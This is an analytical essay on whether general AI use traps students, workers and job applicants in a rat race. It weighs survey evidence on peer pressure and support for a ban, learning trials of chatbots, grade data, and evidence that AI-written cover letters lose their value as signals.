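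The ban question has had no such check. Parents answered yes or no with no money at stake, and the alternative was a return to the way students learned before AI. In the social media study, students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok had to say what they would give up for it. Nobody asked the parents what they would pay for a whole school to go without AI, and some of the 57% who favored a ban might not have paid $20. Their answers therefore give no dollar figure for the collective value and don't show how strongly they wanted a ban.

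Parents' views on a ban also depend on the product. In an experiment with 202 parents, Bursztyn and colleagues compared Khanmigo, a tutor that guides students through a problem, with Photomath, which solves it for them. As more teenagers used the tools, parents' willingness to pay rose at about the same rate for both. But 56% of parents supported banning maths solvers, while only 39% supported banning the tutor. A rise in willingness to pay as other teenagers adopt a tool is therefore poor evidence of a trap on its own, because it also occurs for a tool that most parents would not ban. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that tutors like Khanmigo might offer a way out of the rat race.

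Parents pay for the AI and worry about marks, but teenagers use it for their homework and would bear any loss of skill. Teenagers may also value the free time it gives them more than their parents do.

### Workers and firms

Experiments on AI at work have mostly relied on imagined choices or stated plans. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis and can get help from a senior analyst or an AI tool. The employee sees which her colleagues or manager normally use, and either follows them or doesn't. The client dislikes the report, and the participant rates their regret about the choice on a scale from 1 to 5.

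Choosing AI led to more regret than choosing the analyst. The difference was 1.14 points when the analyst was the usual choice and about 0.62 when AI was. Whether colleagues or the manager set the example made no significant difference. Kornowicz and colleagues conclude that fear of regret drives people to imitate each other's use of AI.

That goes beyond what they measured, since the story made the choice and the participants only reacted to it. More important for the question of a trap, participants whose story had them ask the analyst regretted it about equally whether AI was the usual choice (3.1 to 3.4) or not (3.1 to 3.3). So other people's use made it easier to forgive oneself for using AI, but it didn't make people feel worse about having stayed out. In a collective trap, staying out has to get worse as more people adopt. The result fits the idea that common use makes AI acceptable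 better than the idea that it pressures people to adopt. However, the story involved a single failed report and no competition for rank, and a flat fee of £2 gave participants little reason to imagine it vividly.

Social pressure can also discourage people from using AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which people gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had used a chatbot for a task. A worker whose colleagues feel this way has a reason to avoid AI or to hide that they use it.

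There is stronger evidence that firms respond to their competitors. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues added an experiment to a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms. Most firms underestimated how many of their competitors used AI and robots. Giving a random half of the firms the true figures led them to plan to adopt more robots, but had no significant effect on their plans for AI.

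A follow-up that included firms in other European countries did find an effect for AI. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI, its own expected investment rate rose by about 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign competitors had no such effect. According to UCLA Anderson Review, firms that had overestimated their rivals' adoption generally kept their own plans when they learned the actual figure. If fear of falling behind were driving those plans, we would expect the firms to scale them back.

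These are still plans. The registration of the Italian study, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, includes a follow-up a year later to ask some of the firms what they actually did. Even a large effect on real investment could come from either fear of losing customers or social learning.

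## What students say about pressure, their peers and a ban

Parents may want a ban that their children don't want, so students' own views matter. Many students feel pressure to use AI, and in a large American survey more than half would ban it, but these two groups may be mostly different people. British students are about three times as likely to believe that AI has improved their time at university as that it has made it worse.

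### How many students feel they have to use AI

The most direct figures come from *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), which reports surveys of 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College, a selective American university, and a national sample of 1,003 US college students. In the national sample, 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers did, according to Dartmouth's summary (2026), and 70% thought AI had made take-home work unfair. At Dartmouth the figures were 40% and 70%. Only about a quarter of Dartmouth's undergraduates answered, and women and international students were overrepresented, so the close match with the national sample is reassuring.

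The researchers also surveyed 332 students who were about to start at Dartmouth, and only 14% of them felt this pressure. The survey asked each group about its most recent institution, so these students were probably thinking of high school. Their answers don't fit well with those of the parents who worried about their teenagers falling behind. But students who get into Dartmouth may have needed less help than their classmates, and they already had their places when they answered.

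British students report much less pressure from peers. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a UK think tank. It found that 95% used AI in some way, but only 14% said that other students' use made them more likely to use it for their studies. More of them mentioned improving the quality of their work (47%), saving time (45%) and getting instant support (38%).

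The gap between 39% and 14% is probably due as much to the questions as to the countries. The American students answered a direct question about peers, and it is easy to agree with a feeling that someone else has just described. The British students picked from a list of ten reasons, some of them more flattering than other people's use. Students who picked "Improving the quality of my work" may also have been responding to competition, since a student may want a better essay only because her classmates' essays have improved. The 14% is therefore probably too low, and the 39% may be too high.

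Students can also mean different things by pressure. In *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026), 35 participants, about 30% of the sample, chose peer norms as a reason for using AI in ways that seemed to break course rules. Some felt pressure to conform and others to stay competitive. A student competing for marks might lose something by stopping, but one who uses AI because everybody seems to be doing it may not.

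Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, found a conflict closer to a trap. Her students feared that AI would harm their critical thinking but felt they had to use it, Fortune (2026) reports. In a larger sample, a survey of 1,038 students by the news site Inside Higher Ed, 40% worried that AI was making them and their peers less able to think independently, according to Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026).

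Gallup found that 52% of American school students in Generation Z thought they would need to know how to use AI in college, up from 47% a year earlier, and 48% thought they would need it at work. These are forecasts about what will be useful, and students can expect to need AI without being in competition with others who use it.

The same Gallup research found that about half of Generation Z used AI at least weekly, barely more than the year before. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that even daily users had become less excited and hopeful. Steady use despite falling enthusiasm would be consistent with a trap, but people also lose their excitement about useful things as they get used to them, and daily users were still more hopeful than weekly users.

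In *The Comparative Trap*, Zhang and Lee (2026) looked for a psychological link between competition and heavy AI use. They surveyed 396 Chinese AI users, nearly all aged 19 to 35, about how much they compared themselves with others, how much they feared missing out, and whether their AI use had become a problem. People who compared themselves more also reported more fear of missing out (a correlation of 0.50) and more problematic use (0.46). Zhang and Lee interpret this to mean that comparison leads to fear of missing out, which then leads to excessive use.

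The study's data can't establish the causal chain, because each person answered everything in one questionnaire. Heavy use might make people more afraid of losing access, or a generally anxious person might score high on all the scales. The study also compares people with different temperaments, which doesn't show whether any of them would use AI less if others did.

### What students think their classmates do

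Students believe that their peers misuse AI far more than they admit to doing themselves. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, gives these figures from the national sample of Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon:

| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Students who say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting text with little editing | 8% | 50% |
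| Solving problem sets without taking time to understand | 11% | 49% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Summarizing readings | 39% | 60% |
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |

The researchers suggest that students may be hiding their own cheating or overestimating how often others cheat. They also consider whether students were reporting the worst thing they had seen any peer do. If each student knows the habits of eight others, and the 8% who copy and paste are spread evenly among them, about 49% of students would know at least one person who does it. That is almost exactly the share in the table, and it doesn't require anyone to be lying or mistaken.

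By the same arithmetic, nearly everyone would also know someone who uses AI to explain concepts, but only 58% said their peers did. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon make a similar argument: if students were just reporting any behaviour they had seen, the two columns shouldn't match so well for the more helpful uses. That weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because students are more likely to hear about a classmate who pasted in an AI-written essay than one who asked a chatbot about photosynthesis.

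*Underreporting of AI use* (2024), by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, examines the same kind of gap among 338 students there. About 60% said that they used AI, while 90% thought that the average student did. The researchers treat both figures as estimates of how many students use AI, and conclude that under-reporting explains much of the difference. Taken literally, though, the answers don't conflict, because if 60% of students use AI, then the average student does use it and the 90% are right.

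The researchers have some direct evidence for this from a separate survey, in which they asked 98 undergraduates about the gap. Some answered that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone, according to The Hechinger Report. Another thought that students feared getting caught. But other explanations suggested that students overestimate how much their peers use AI. One student suspected that a small group relied on chatbots for coursework and made the rest think that most people did. AI use is also easier to notice than its absence, because other students can see an open ChatGPT window in a lecture.

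Comparing what students report about themselves with what they believe about others can't settle this, because the gap would be the same either way. Settling it would require data on what students actually do, such as usage logs they agree to share.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as use. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed 634 students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, in the winter of 2024–25. On average, students thought that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. The revised version of the paper compares this with the 61.6% who reported using it at least a few times a month, an overestimate of about 4 points. But "regularly" could also mean weekly. In the first version of the paper, only about 37% used AI that often, which would make the overestimate 28 points. If any use counts, the figure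 is 82.5%, and students underestimated their peers by 17 points.

High school students may be right about how many of their classmates misuse AI. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 80% thought that many or almost all of their classmates used AI in ways their teachers would not approve of, and only 25% said they had never done so themselves. Some of the others may have done so only once, but the gap between what students believe about their classmates and what they admit about themselves is much smaller than among college students.

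### How a false belief can create real pressure

A misperceived norm is a shared false belief about what most others do or approve of. Students act on what they think their classmates are doing, so a false belief can push them into using AI just as a true one can.

The small model from earlier shows how overestimating classmates' use could start a trap. In one version (r = 1 and k = 3), a student is better off using the chatbot only if more than about 58% of the others use it. Suppose half of them do. A student who knows this doesn't use it, because using it would leave her 0.25 worse off. A student who thinks 90% use it expects to be about 1.4 better off, so she uses it too. Once enough students have made this mistake, use passes 58% and not using the chatbot becomes the worse choice. Correcting the belief at the start would have prevented this, but it no longer helps once use has passed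 58%.

If rank mattered more, as with r = 5, each student would use the chatbot regardless of what she believed about the others. A campaign to correct those beliefs would then not change whether students use it. This is one reason to find out what kind of pressure students face before designing a remedy.

Colleges have tried such campaigns against heavy drinking. The Hechinger Report says many stopped warning about binge drinking and instead publicized statistics showing that most students drank moderately. Some public health officials say heavy drinking then declined, although this alone doesn't show the campaigns caused the decline.

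People can also misjudge what others approve of. In a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller, which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarizes, Princeton students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student was. Those who believed their views differed from other students' did less about it and felt more alienated. Students who dislike AI might likewise keep quiet because they assume everyone else is happy with it.

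Dartmouth recommends that colleges publish what students say about their own use, which may relieve the pressure to keep up. This is sensible if students overestimate each other's use. But if students are hiding their use, the published figures would be too low, and an honest student who believed them would underestimate her competition. Dartmouth's figures leave both possibilities open, so a college would take a risk by advertising that only 8% of students copy and paste.

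Seeing others use AI can also remove a fear instead of creating pressure. In a programming course that allowed chatbots, students overestimated how much their peers used them, according to *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024). As use became more visible, some hesitant students became more comfortable with it, including one who had at first been afraid of using chatbots too much and getting caught. Such students may be better off, even though they take up AI because others do.

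### Why wanting a ban doesn't show that students are trapped

The most dramatic figures come from Fizz, a social media app for college students. Its *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can’t* (2026) reports that 55.7% of the students surveyed would permanently ban AI tomorrow. TechRadar's *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'* reports that 96% of them used AI. If both figures are right, at least half of the students use AI and would also ban it.

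This looks less like a trap when students are grouped by how much they use AI. Only about one in five of those who used it several times a day would ban it, so support for a ban must be well above 56% among some of the lighter users. Most lighter users also don't think they need AI. The share who said schoolwork would become much harder without it was 68% among the heaviest users, 42% among weekly users, 22% among those who used it a few times a month and 9% among those who used it less than monthly.

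Someone who uses a chatbot every few weeks and wouldn't miss it can stop, so she isn't in a collective trap, even if she has good reasons to want a ban.

The heaviest users have more to lose, and 46.7% of them feel significant pressure to use AI for fear of falling behind in the job market. But the published figures don't show whether these are the same people who would ban it. One in five students want a ban, and just over two-thirds say schoolwork would be much harder without AI. These shares add up to less than 100%, so the two groups may not overlap at all, though they probably do. Fizz could count the students in both groups from the individual answers.

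Among students who wanted a ban, 35.4% cited environmental damage and data centres, the most common reason, while 28% cited cognitive decline and dependence and 11.4% cited job loss. Environmental damage is an externality that one student could hardly reduce by quitting, so it makes sense for her to prefer a ban to quitting alone. If that damage harmed users more than AI benefited them, they would be in a trap by the definition used here.

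But these students are more likely to be thinking of harm to other people or to nature. They might benefit from AI themselves and still think it should not exist, just as a frequent flyer might support a tax that would stop her from flying. Their objection does not depend on marks, rank or pressure from classmates. Cleaner electricity would address much of it, but would not help a student who felt forced to use AI to keep up.

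TechRadar quotes Fizz's conclusion that Generation Z would hand AI back tomorrow, "as long as everyone else did too." A vote for a ban supports the claim that students would give up AI if everyone else did, since a ban applies to everybody. The quote also implies that they would not give it up alone, but to show that, Fizz would also have had to ask them about quitting alone.

The sample is also a problem because students on 791 campuses chose whether to answer, and Fizz doesn't mention weighting the results to match American students in general. The opening question received 9,727 responses, but only 5,282 students finished the survey, so 46% dropped out. Those who stayed may have had stronger feelings about AI in either direction. Fizz is also a company that wants publicity and competes with chatbots for students' time. The 55.7% could still be accurate, but it is weak evidence about students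 as a whole.

### Students who say that AI has helped them

Stephenson and Armstrong asked British students how the use of generative AI had affected their experience as students. Their experience had improved for 49% and worsened for 16%, while 35% saw no significant effect. The question wasn't limited to students' own use, so they could also take into account harm from their classmates' use. This brings it closer to measuring collective value than most survey questions, and the answers are evidence against a trap for most of these students. The survey was sponsored by Kortext, a study software company whose products include AI tools, but an independent polling firm collected the answers.

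The comparison has a weakness that is hard to avoid, because most of these undergraduates had never been at university without ChatGPT. It came out in late 2022, and they answered in December 2025. They had to imagine studying without it, and time saved on an essay is easier to notice than skills that failed to develop.

Some of the 16% describe harms that a trap would involve. A few complained that classmates who used AI got higher marks than those who did their own work. Others said that teachers had made assignments or exams harder because of AI, and one would have preferred "no AI and more manageable assignments." The models discussed earlier included this kind of extra loss for people who stay out. Students who had never used AI worried that they would be accused of it anyway because of detection software, so other people's use harmed them even without any competition for marks. Stephenson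 and Armstrong give no percentages for these complaints, but attribute the first two to a few or a small number of students.

At Middlebury, most students thought that AI helped them learn. In the revised figures, 68.5% said that it improved their understanding of course material, but only 37.6% said that it improved their grades, and 59.2% saw no effect on grades. If students used AI mainly to get ahead of each other, we would expect more of them to think that it raised their marks. One could reply that in a rat race the gains cancel out, so students might truthfully see no effect. But that wouldn't explain why so many report better understanding, which is an absolute gain if they are right. (Whether they are right is a matter for learning trials, because people can easily mistake a clear explanation for having learned something.)

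The Middlebury answers also show why a student might oppose a ban even if she would prefer a world without AI. With no restrictions, 52.5% said they would be likely to use AI, compared with 13.4% under a ban. So most expected to comply, but some pointed out that students who obeyed would fall behind those who cheated. Answers to a question about a ban therefore depend both on whether students would like everyone to stop and on whether they believe everyone would.

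Other students want to be taught about AI more than they want it banned. Scripps News' *Nearly a third of college students use AI* reports on a survey by American University's Kogod School of Business, in which more than 80% of students had used AI for academic work in the past six months and students asked for more advanced and practical training. In 2026, 42.6% said potential employers had asked about their AI skills, up from 11.6% in 2024. The students also wanted clearer norms, and over half were concerned about academic integrity, according to Axios. Business students are probably keener on AI than most, but Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon also found strong demand for teaching about AI.

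Students' desire for AI training is weaker evidence against a trap than it looks. A student who wishes AI had never been invented still has good reason to want training if employers ask about AI skills and her classmates are improving theirs. Wanting training shows that these skills are worth having now, which would be true with or without a trap.

### Asking the same student two questions

A survey that wanted to detect a trap would have to put two questions to each student and keep her answers together:

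1. If other students kept using AI as they do now, would you be better or worse off without it for the next year?
2. If no student, including you, could use AI for the next year, would you be better or worse off than you are now?

A student is in a trap if she would be worse off in the first case but better off in the second. If she would be worse off in both, AI benefits her even after accounting for others' use of it. If she would be better off in both, she could stop using AI today, so something other than competition must be keeping her on it, such as habit or a teacher who requires it.

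The second question should specify that everyone complies and whether teachers would go back to their old assignments. Otherwise the student has to guess both. It should ask only about her own life, with a separate question about the environment and other people. Attaching sums of money, as in the experiment on TikTok and Instagram, would also show how strongly she feels.

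## Trials of whether AI help leaves students knowing more

Many students say that AI helps them understand their courses. If they are right, general use of AI is probably not a trap in education, even if the pressure to keep up is strong. In the small model from earlier, a chatbot that teaches would replace the loss from learning less with a gain from learning more, and the whole class would be better off. If AI raises marks but not knowledge, the higher marks only help students compete with each other.

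Researchers can test this by letting some students study with a chatbot, taking it away, and then testing everyone without it.

### Tests without the chatbot

The best-known trial, which Bursztyn and colleagues used to warn parents, is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practised maths with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, or with no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam that everyone took unaided in the same 90-minute session. Students with the hints did about as well on the exam as those without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't leave students knowing more.

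The 17% loss was smaller than it sounds, because students without AI averaged only about 30 on a 100-point exam, so the figures in Contractor and Reyes (2026) imply a loss of about five points. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, their paper, converts the 17% to 0.19 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread.

Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 randomized trials, including this one, that compared students with and without AI on a later test without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That would move a student from the middle of her class to about the 58th percentile if nobody else improved. The seven largest trials gave very different results:

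| Place and subject | Students | AI help | Effect on unaided test, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,423 | Gemini's tutoring mode in half of lessons | +0.26 |
| Turkey, maths | 839 | Ordinary chatbot | −0.19 |
| | | Chatbot that withheld answers | −0.01 |
| Nigeria, English | 759 | Chatbot in after-school classes | +0.24 |
| Nottingham, Esperanto | 572 | ChatGPT | +0.04 |
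| | | ChatGPT with advice on using it to learn | −0.12 |
| China, physics | 349 | Hints or feedback on homework | +0.03 to +0.21 |
| Berlin, economics | 334 | Tutor available throughout | +0.34 |
| | | Tutor available after ten minutes' reading | +0.13 |
| Munich, programming | 275 | ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| | | Tutor designed for the course | −0.07 |

The World Bank's trial in Nigeria is among the most encouraging, because students also did better on their school's regular end-of-term exam, by 0.21 standard deviations. But they used the chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, in after-school classes with a teacher guiding them, so some of the gain may have come from the teacher and the extra hours.

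The other seven trials each had fewer than 200 students, and the six largest effects of all came from them. We would expect this if researchers tend to publish small trials only when the results are impressive, in which case the average of 0.19 is too high.

### Thirty-five minutes with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes ran their own trial with 211 students at Middlebury College in spring 2025. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About half could use ordinary ChatGPT however they liked, and the rest could use the web but no AI. Supervisors watched the room. Correct answers and better essays earned tickets in a prize lottery, which gave students a reason to learn the topic as well as finish the essay.

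Everyone then answered five questions without AI. The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, without having been told to expect it, the students answered ten more questions and wrote a second essay, again without AI. The AI group still scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50%. Each lead amounts to about four-tenths of one question. Graders who didn't know which students had used AI also rated the AI group's second essays higher.

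Both test results have weaknesses. Almost 10% more of the AI group admitted to breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding all the students who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. In the second session, nobody admitted to cheating and the supervisors caught no one, but the confidence interval for the later gain just includes zero.

The 35-minute limit also matters, because most students used all of it with or without AI, since they had little else to do in the laboratory. At home, a student with a chatbot might have stopped after ten minutes. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't claim that widespread AI use would raise learning overall. Their trial is better evidence that students can learn at least as much from half an hour of study with an ordinary chatbot as from half an hour without one.

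They also asked the students to guess how much AI had affected, or would have affected, their scores on the second test. Students who hadn't been allowed AI thought it would have added 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. Those who had been allowed it guessed 3 points, which was close to the measured effect. A student who doesn't use AI may therefore greatly overestimate how much her classmates are learning from it, and feel more pressure to use it than the facts justify.

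### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Students decide for themselves how long to spend on homework. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary school students in a county in central China, using up to 30 months of school records. It compared how students' results changed after they started using AI with the results of students who never did.

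Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Students who had used AI for two years or more scored 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them.

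The Chinese students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who took it up might already have been losing interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students in the sample had such a large fall in exam scores over six months without using AI. Hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if loss of interest alone explained the falls, more non-users should have had them. This makes it likely that AI did some harm.

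The size of the harm is harder to believe. Monthly exam scores fell by 20%, or 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom tenth of her year. Strömberg and colleagues compare their 20% with the 17% in Turkey, but percentages depend on how hard the exam is. The Turkish loss was 0.19 standard deviations, while the Chinese loss is about 0.7 even when they measure it against the wider spread of scores within single subjects. Months of skipped practice could well do more damage than one session. But students themselves reported when they started using AI, and none of the 14 trials lasted close to two years. The loss after five months of use also shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers adapted.

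Even if the full loss is real, these students may not be in a collective trap. A student who has AI do her homework gets higher homework scores and more free time, but she falls behind in the exams that decide which high school and college she can enter. Like the smoker from earlier, she could benefit from stopping even if everyone else carried on. She might still be trapped if teachers rewarded high homework scores, or set so much homework that nobody could finish it without AI.

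### How to tell higher marks from more learning

A trap is more likely where unsupervised work, such as essays and problem sets, counts towards the final mark, because AI can then raise the mark without the student learning anything. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, looked for this in the records of 138,386 students at a public university in the American Midwest. They used course outlines from 2019 to determine how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work, then compared grades before and after ChatGPT's release.

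If AI mainly helps students learn, grades should rise in all kinds of courses, including those with supervised exams. If it mainly does their work, grades should rise most in courses that rely on unsupervised work.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, grades in courses marked entirely on unsupervised work rose 0.01 to 0.07 points more, on a four-point scale, than grades in fully supervised courses. The range reflects uncertainty about how long the pandemic affected grading. They ruled out a difference larger than 0.11 points, less than half the step from a B− to a B. They also found no change in how well students thought they understood the material.

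Two earlier studies summarized by Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found clearer signs of AI doing students' work. At an Israeli university, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026) estimated that average grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses marked mostly on take-home work. At a public university in Texas, Chirikov (2026) estimated a rise of 0.12 on the four-point scale for courses made up entirely of writing and coding, compared with courses that had neither. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues consider these effects too small to undermine grades as a signal to employers. But Chirikov also found that the share of A grades rose by about 13 percentage points, which would matter a good deal to anyone comparing applicants by their number of A's.

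Small changes in average grades are also weaker evidence against a trap than they seem. If a teacher gives A's to the best 30% of the class, the average stays the same however many students have a chatbot write their essays. Students who use one move up at the expense of those who don't, which is a positional gain. The records also don't show which students in a course used AI, and the archive of course outlines leaves out some of the largest programmes, including business and computer science, where AI use may be especially common.

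The researchers had one way to check whether students' ranking had changed. Before the pandemic, a student who scored 100 points higher than a classmate on the SAT, a college admissions test, typically earned a grade 0.21 points higher in the same course. If AI were doing much of the work, this link should have weakened more in courses with more unsupervised work. They found no such difference, and their estimates rule out a weakening of more than about a sixth. So grades still seem to sort students much as before. But students took the SAT before college, so this check wouldn't detect a whole class learning less.

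When all marks rise, how well they distinguish students depends on how they rise. Suppose one student's essay deserves 70 and another's 85. If AI adds ten points to each, an employer who knows this can still tell the students apart, and neither has gained an advantage. If AI writes both essays and both get 90, the better student can no longer use her mark to show that she is better. Employers will look for something else, such as an interview or the name of her college. She has good reason to want the old system back, but the weaker student may not. The Israeli results partly fit this pattern, since the largest gains went to students about a quarter of the way up from the bottom. Grades also have a maximum, so a general rise leaves more students tied at the top.

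### When the whole class uses AI

Most trials compare students who have AI with others at the same school who don't, so they miss anything that AI does to both groups. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues cite interviews and similar studies in which students turned to chatbots instead of classmates or instructors. A student who used to learn by talking problems through with friends might then learn less, even if she doesn't use a chatbot herself. Teachers might also change their lessons once most of the class has AI. A trial that gives a chatbot to a few students for an hour will not detect either effect.

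Giving AI to whole classes solves part of this problem. The trial in Sierra Leone randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms to use Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. Its gain of 0.26 standard deviations therefore includes any effects students had on each other in class. This is about the best evidence that AI can produce an absolute gain in learning for a whole class. However, Google's own researchers ran the trial, and the students used a tutoring mode during lessons rather than a chatbot of their choice at home.

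In the Chinese county, around 80% of students used AI by June 2025, so any strong harm to non-users should have been visible. However, non-users did no worse in exams when more of their classmates used AI. This is encouraging, but it concerns only what non-users knew. Their homework scores would still have looked worse than those of classmates who used AI.

Even trials of whole classes can't show what happens when everyone of the same age has learned with AI and competes for the same university places.

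### Using AI as a tutor or a ghostwriter

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from how students used AI. A student can ask a chatbot to explain gene editing and then write her essay, or she can ask it to write the essay. Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the Middlebury students' conversations with ChatGPT and sort them accordingly. The first essays of students who used it only as a ghostwriter were rated 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI. A week later, when they had to write without AI, this advantage was gone. Students who used it only as a tutor did slightly better than the group without AI on both the later test and the later essay.

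We would expect this if students got better marks by having ChatGPT write for them and learned more by having it explain things. But the published sample sizes imply that only seven students used it solely to write for them, and they chose to use it this way, so they may have been less interested in learning to begin with. Another 20 or so students used ChatGPT for both writing and explanations, and they did at least as well on the tests as those who used it only as a tutor. Letting a chatbot write part of an essay may do little harm to a student who also uses it to understand the subject.

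Better evidence comes from six experiments, reviewed by Contractor and Reyes, that randomly steered some people towards using the same tool to learn. In four of them, this raised later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. The Turkish trial was one of the four, with a difference of 0.18 between the chatbot that withheld answers and the one that gave them. In Munich, students learned no more from the specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In Nottingham, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores. So the way people use AI matters, but advice and a well-designed tutor don't always change it enough to improve learning.

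Outside experiments, students may commonly have AI do their homework for them. About 81% of the AI users in the Chinese county finished their homework much faster than even the quickest students without AI, scored highly on it, and then did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on their homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams, although their higher homework scores suggest that they did use AI.

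Students may also understate how much they use AI to write. Records at Middlebury show that 29% of students with access asked ChatGPT to draft text, but only 17% said so a week later. The gap was smaller for explanations, which 56% asked for and 46% reported. This supports the suspicion that students report less use for themselves than for their peers partly because they hide their own.

Most students who have AI write their essays seem to know that doing so can harm their learning. More than half of the Middlebury students who explained how AI affects learning said that it depends on how people use it, and Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that 92% of Dartmouth students thought AI use harms writing skills. But knowing this doesn't remove the temptation. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a student is more likely to have a chatbot write her essay when it would write a better one than she would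 and when she values knowledge less.

Competition could also push a student to have AI write her essays, even if she would rather use it as a tutor. If her classmates' AI-written essays raise the standard for an A, she may have to choose between learning more and keeping her marks up. If most of the class faces that choice and puts marks first, they could all be in a trap, even with a chatbot that would have taught them something as a tutor. She has much less reason to put marks ahead of learning if her marks come from an exam she sits without AI, because what she learns from a tutor then helps her marks too.

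## Job applications, grant proposals and papers: gains that cancel when everyone writes with AI

A teacher may learn little about a student from an AI-written essay, and employers have much the same problem with AI-written cover letters. But applicants compete for a single job, whereas everyone in a class can learn more, so we expect most of the gain from a better application to come at other applicants' expense. Evidence from an online job market largely supports this, though the losses seem to fall on the strongest applicants while some weaker ones benefit. AI also seems to help scientists write more, but it is harder to tell how much of the extra writing is valuable.

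### Why a good letter used to mean something

In economics, a signal is an action that takes money or effort and from which other people infer something they can't observe. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that this works if the action is easier or less expensive for people who have the hidden quality. A capable applicant who wants the job can quickly write a letter about it because she already knows how she would do the work. Someone less able, or applying for fifty jobs at once, would need much more effort and may not bother. So the employer can learn something from the letter even if the job involves no writing.

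Suppose five strong and five weak applicants want a job that pays $250. A tailored letter takes effort worth $10 for a strong applicant and $60 for a weak one. If only the strong applicants write one, each has a one in five chance of the job, worth $50, and ends up $40 ahead on average. A weak applicant who joined them would have a one in six chance, worth about $42, which is less than the $60 of effort. So the weak applicants don't write letters, and the employer always hires someone strong.

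Now AI writes an equally good letter for $1 of effort, and the employer can't tell who used it. All ten applicants send one, and the employer has to pick at random:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain of a strong applicant | $40 | $24 |
| Average gain of a weak applicant | $0 | $24 |
| Chance that the employer hires someone strong | 100% | 50% |

The strong applicants are in a collective trap. AI has an individual value of $9 for each of them, because one who kept writing by hand would gain only $15, $9 less than with AI. But its collective value is −$16, because each is $16 worse off than before AI existed. The weak applicants are $24 better off, so they are not in a trap. Applicants as a group gain $40, because they spend $10 on letters instead of $50. That saving is an absolute gain, and the rest of the change is a transfer from strong applicants to weak ones.

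Even the time saved can disappear. If everyone uses it to apply for twice as many jobs, and there are no more jobs than before, no more people get hired and employers have twice as many letters to read.

### Letters on a freelancing website

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with records from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief letter. Their data cover about 61,000 programming jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade about 1.6 million of the letters on how well each fitted the job advertisement. A letter got no credit for being tailored if the applicant had pasted nearly the same one elsewhere.

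The before-and-after figures are measurements or, in the case of the value of a letter, estimates from employers' actual choices:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Applications per job that the employer probably considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Chance that an application wins, compared with before | 100% | 45% |
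| Chance that a job is filled by an applicant, compared with before | 100% | 97% |

"Better" here means better by one standard deviation, and the $14.85 comes from jobs posted after late March 2024. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a letter tailored it more closely to the job and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so employers had good reason to care about the letters. After ChatGPT, how well a letter fitted the job no longer predicted the rating. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time were better tailored.

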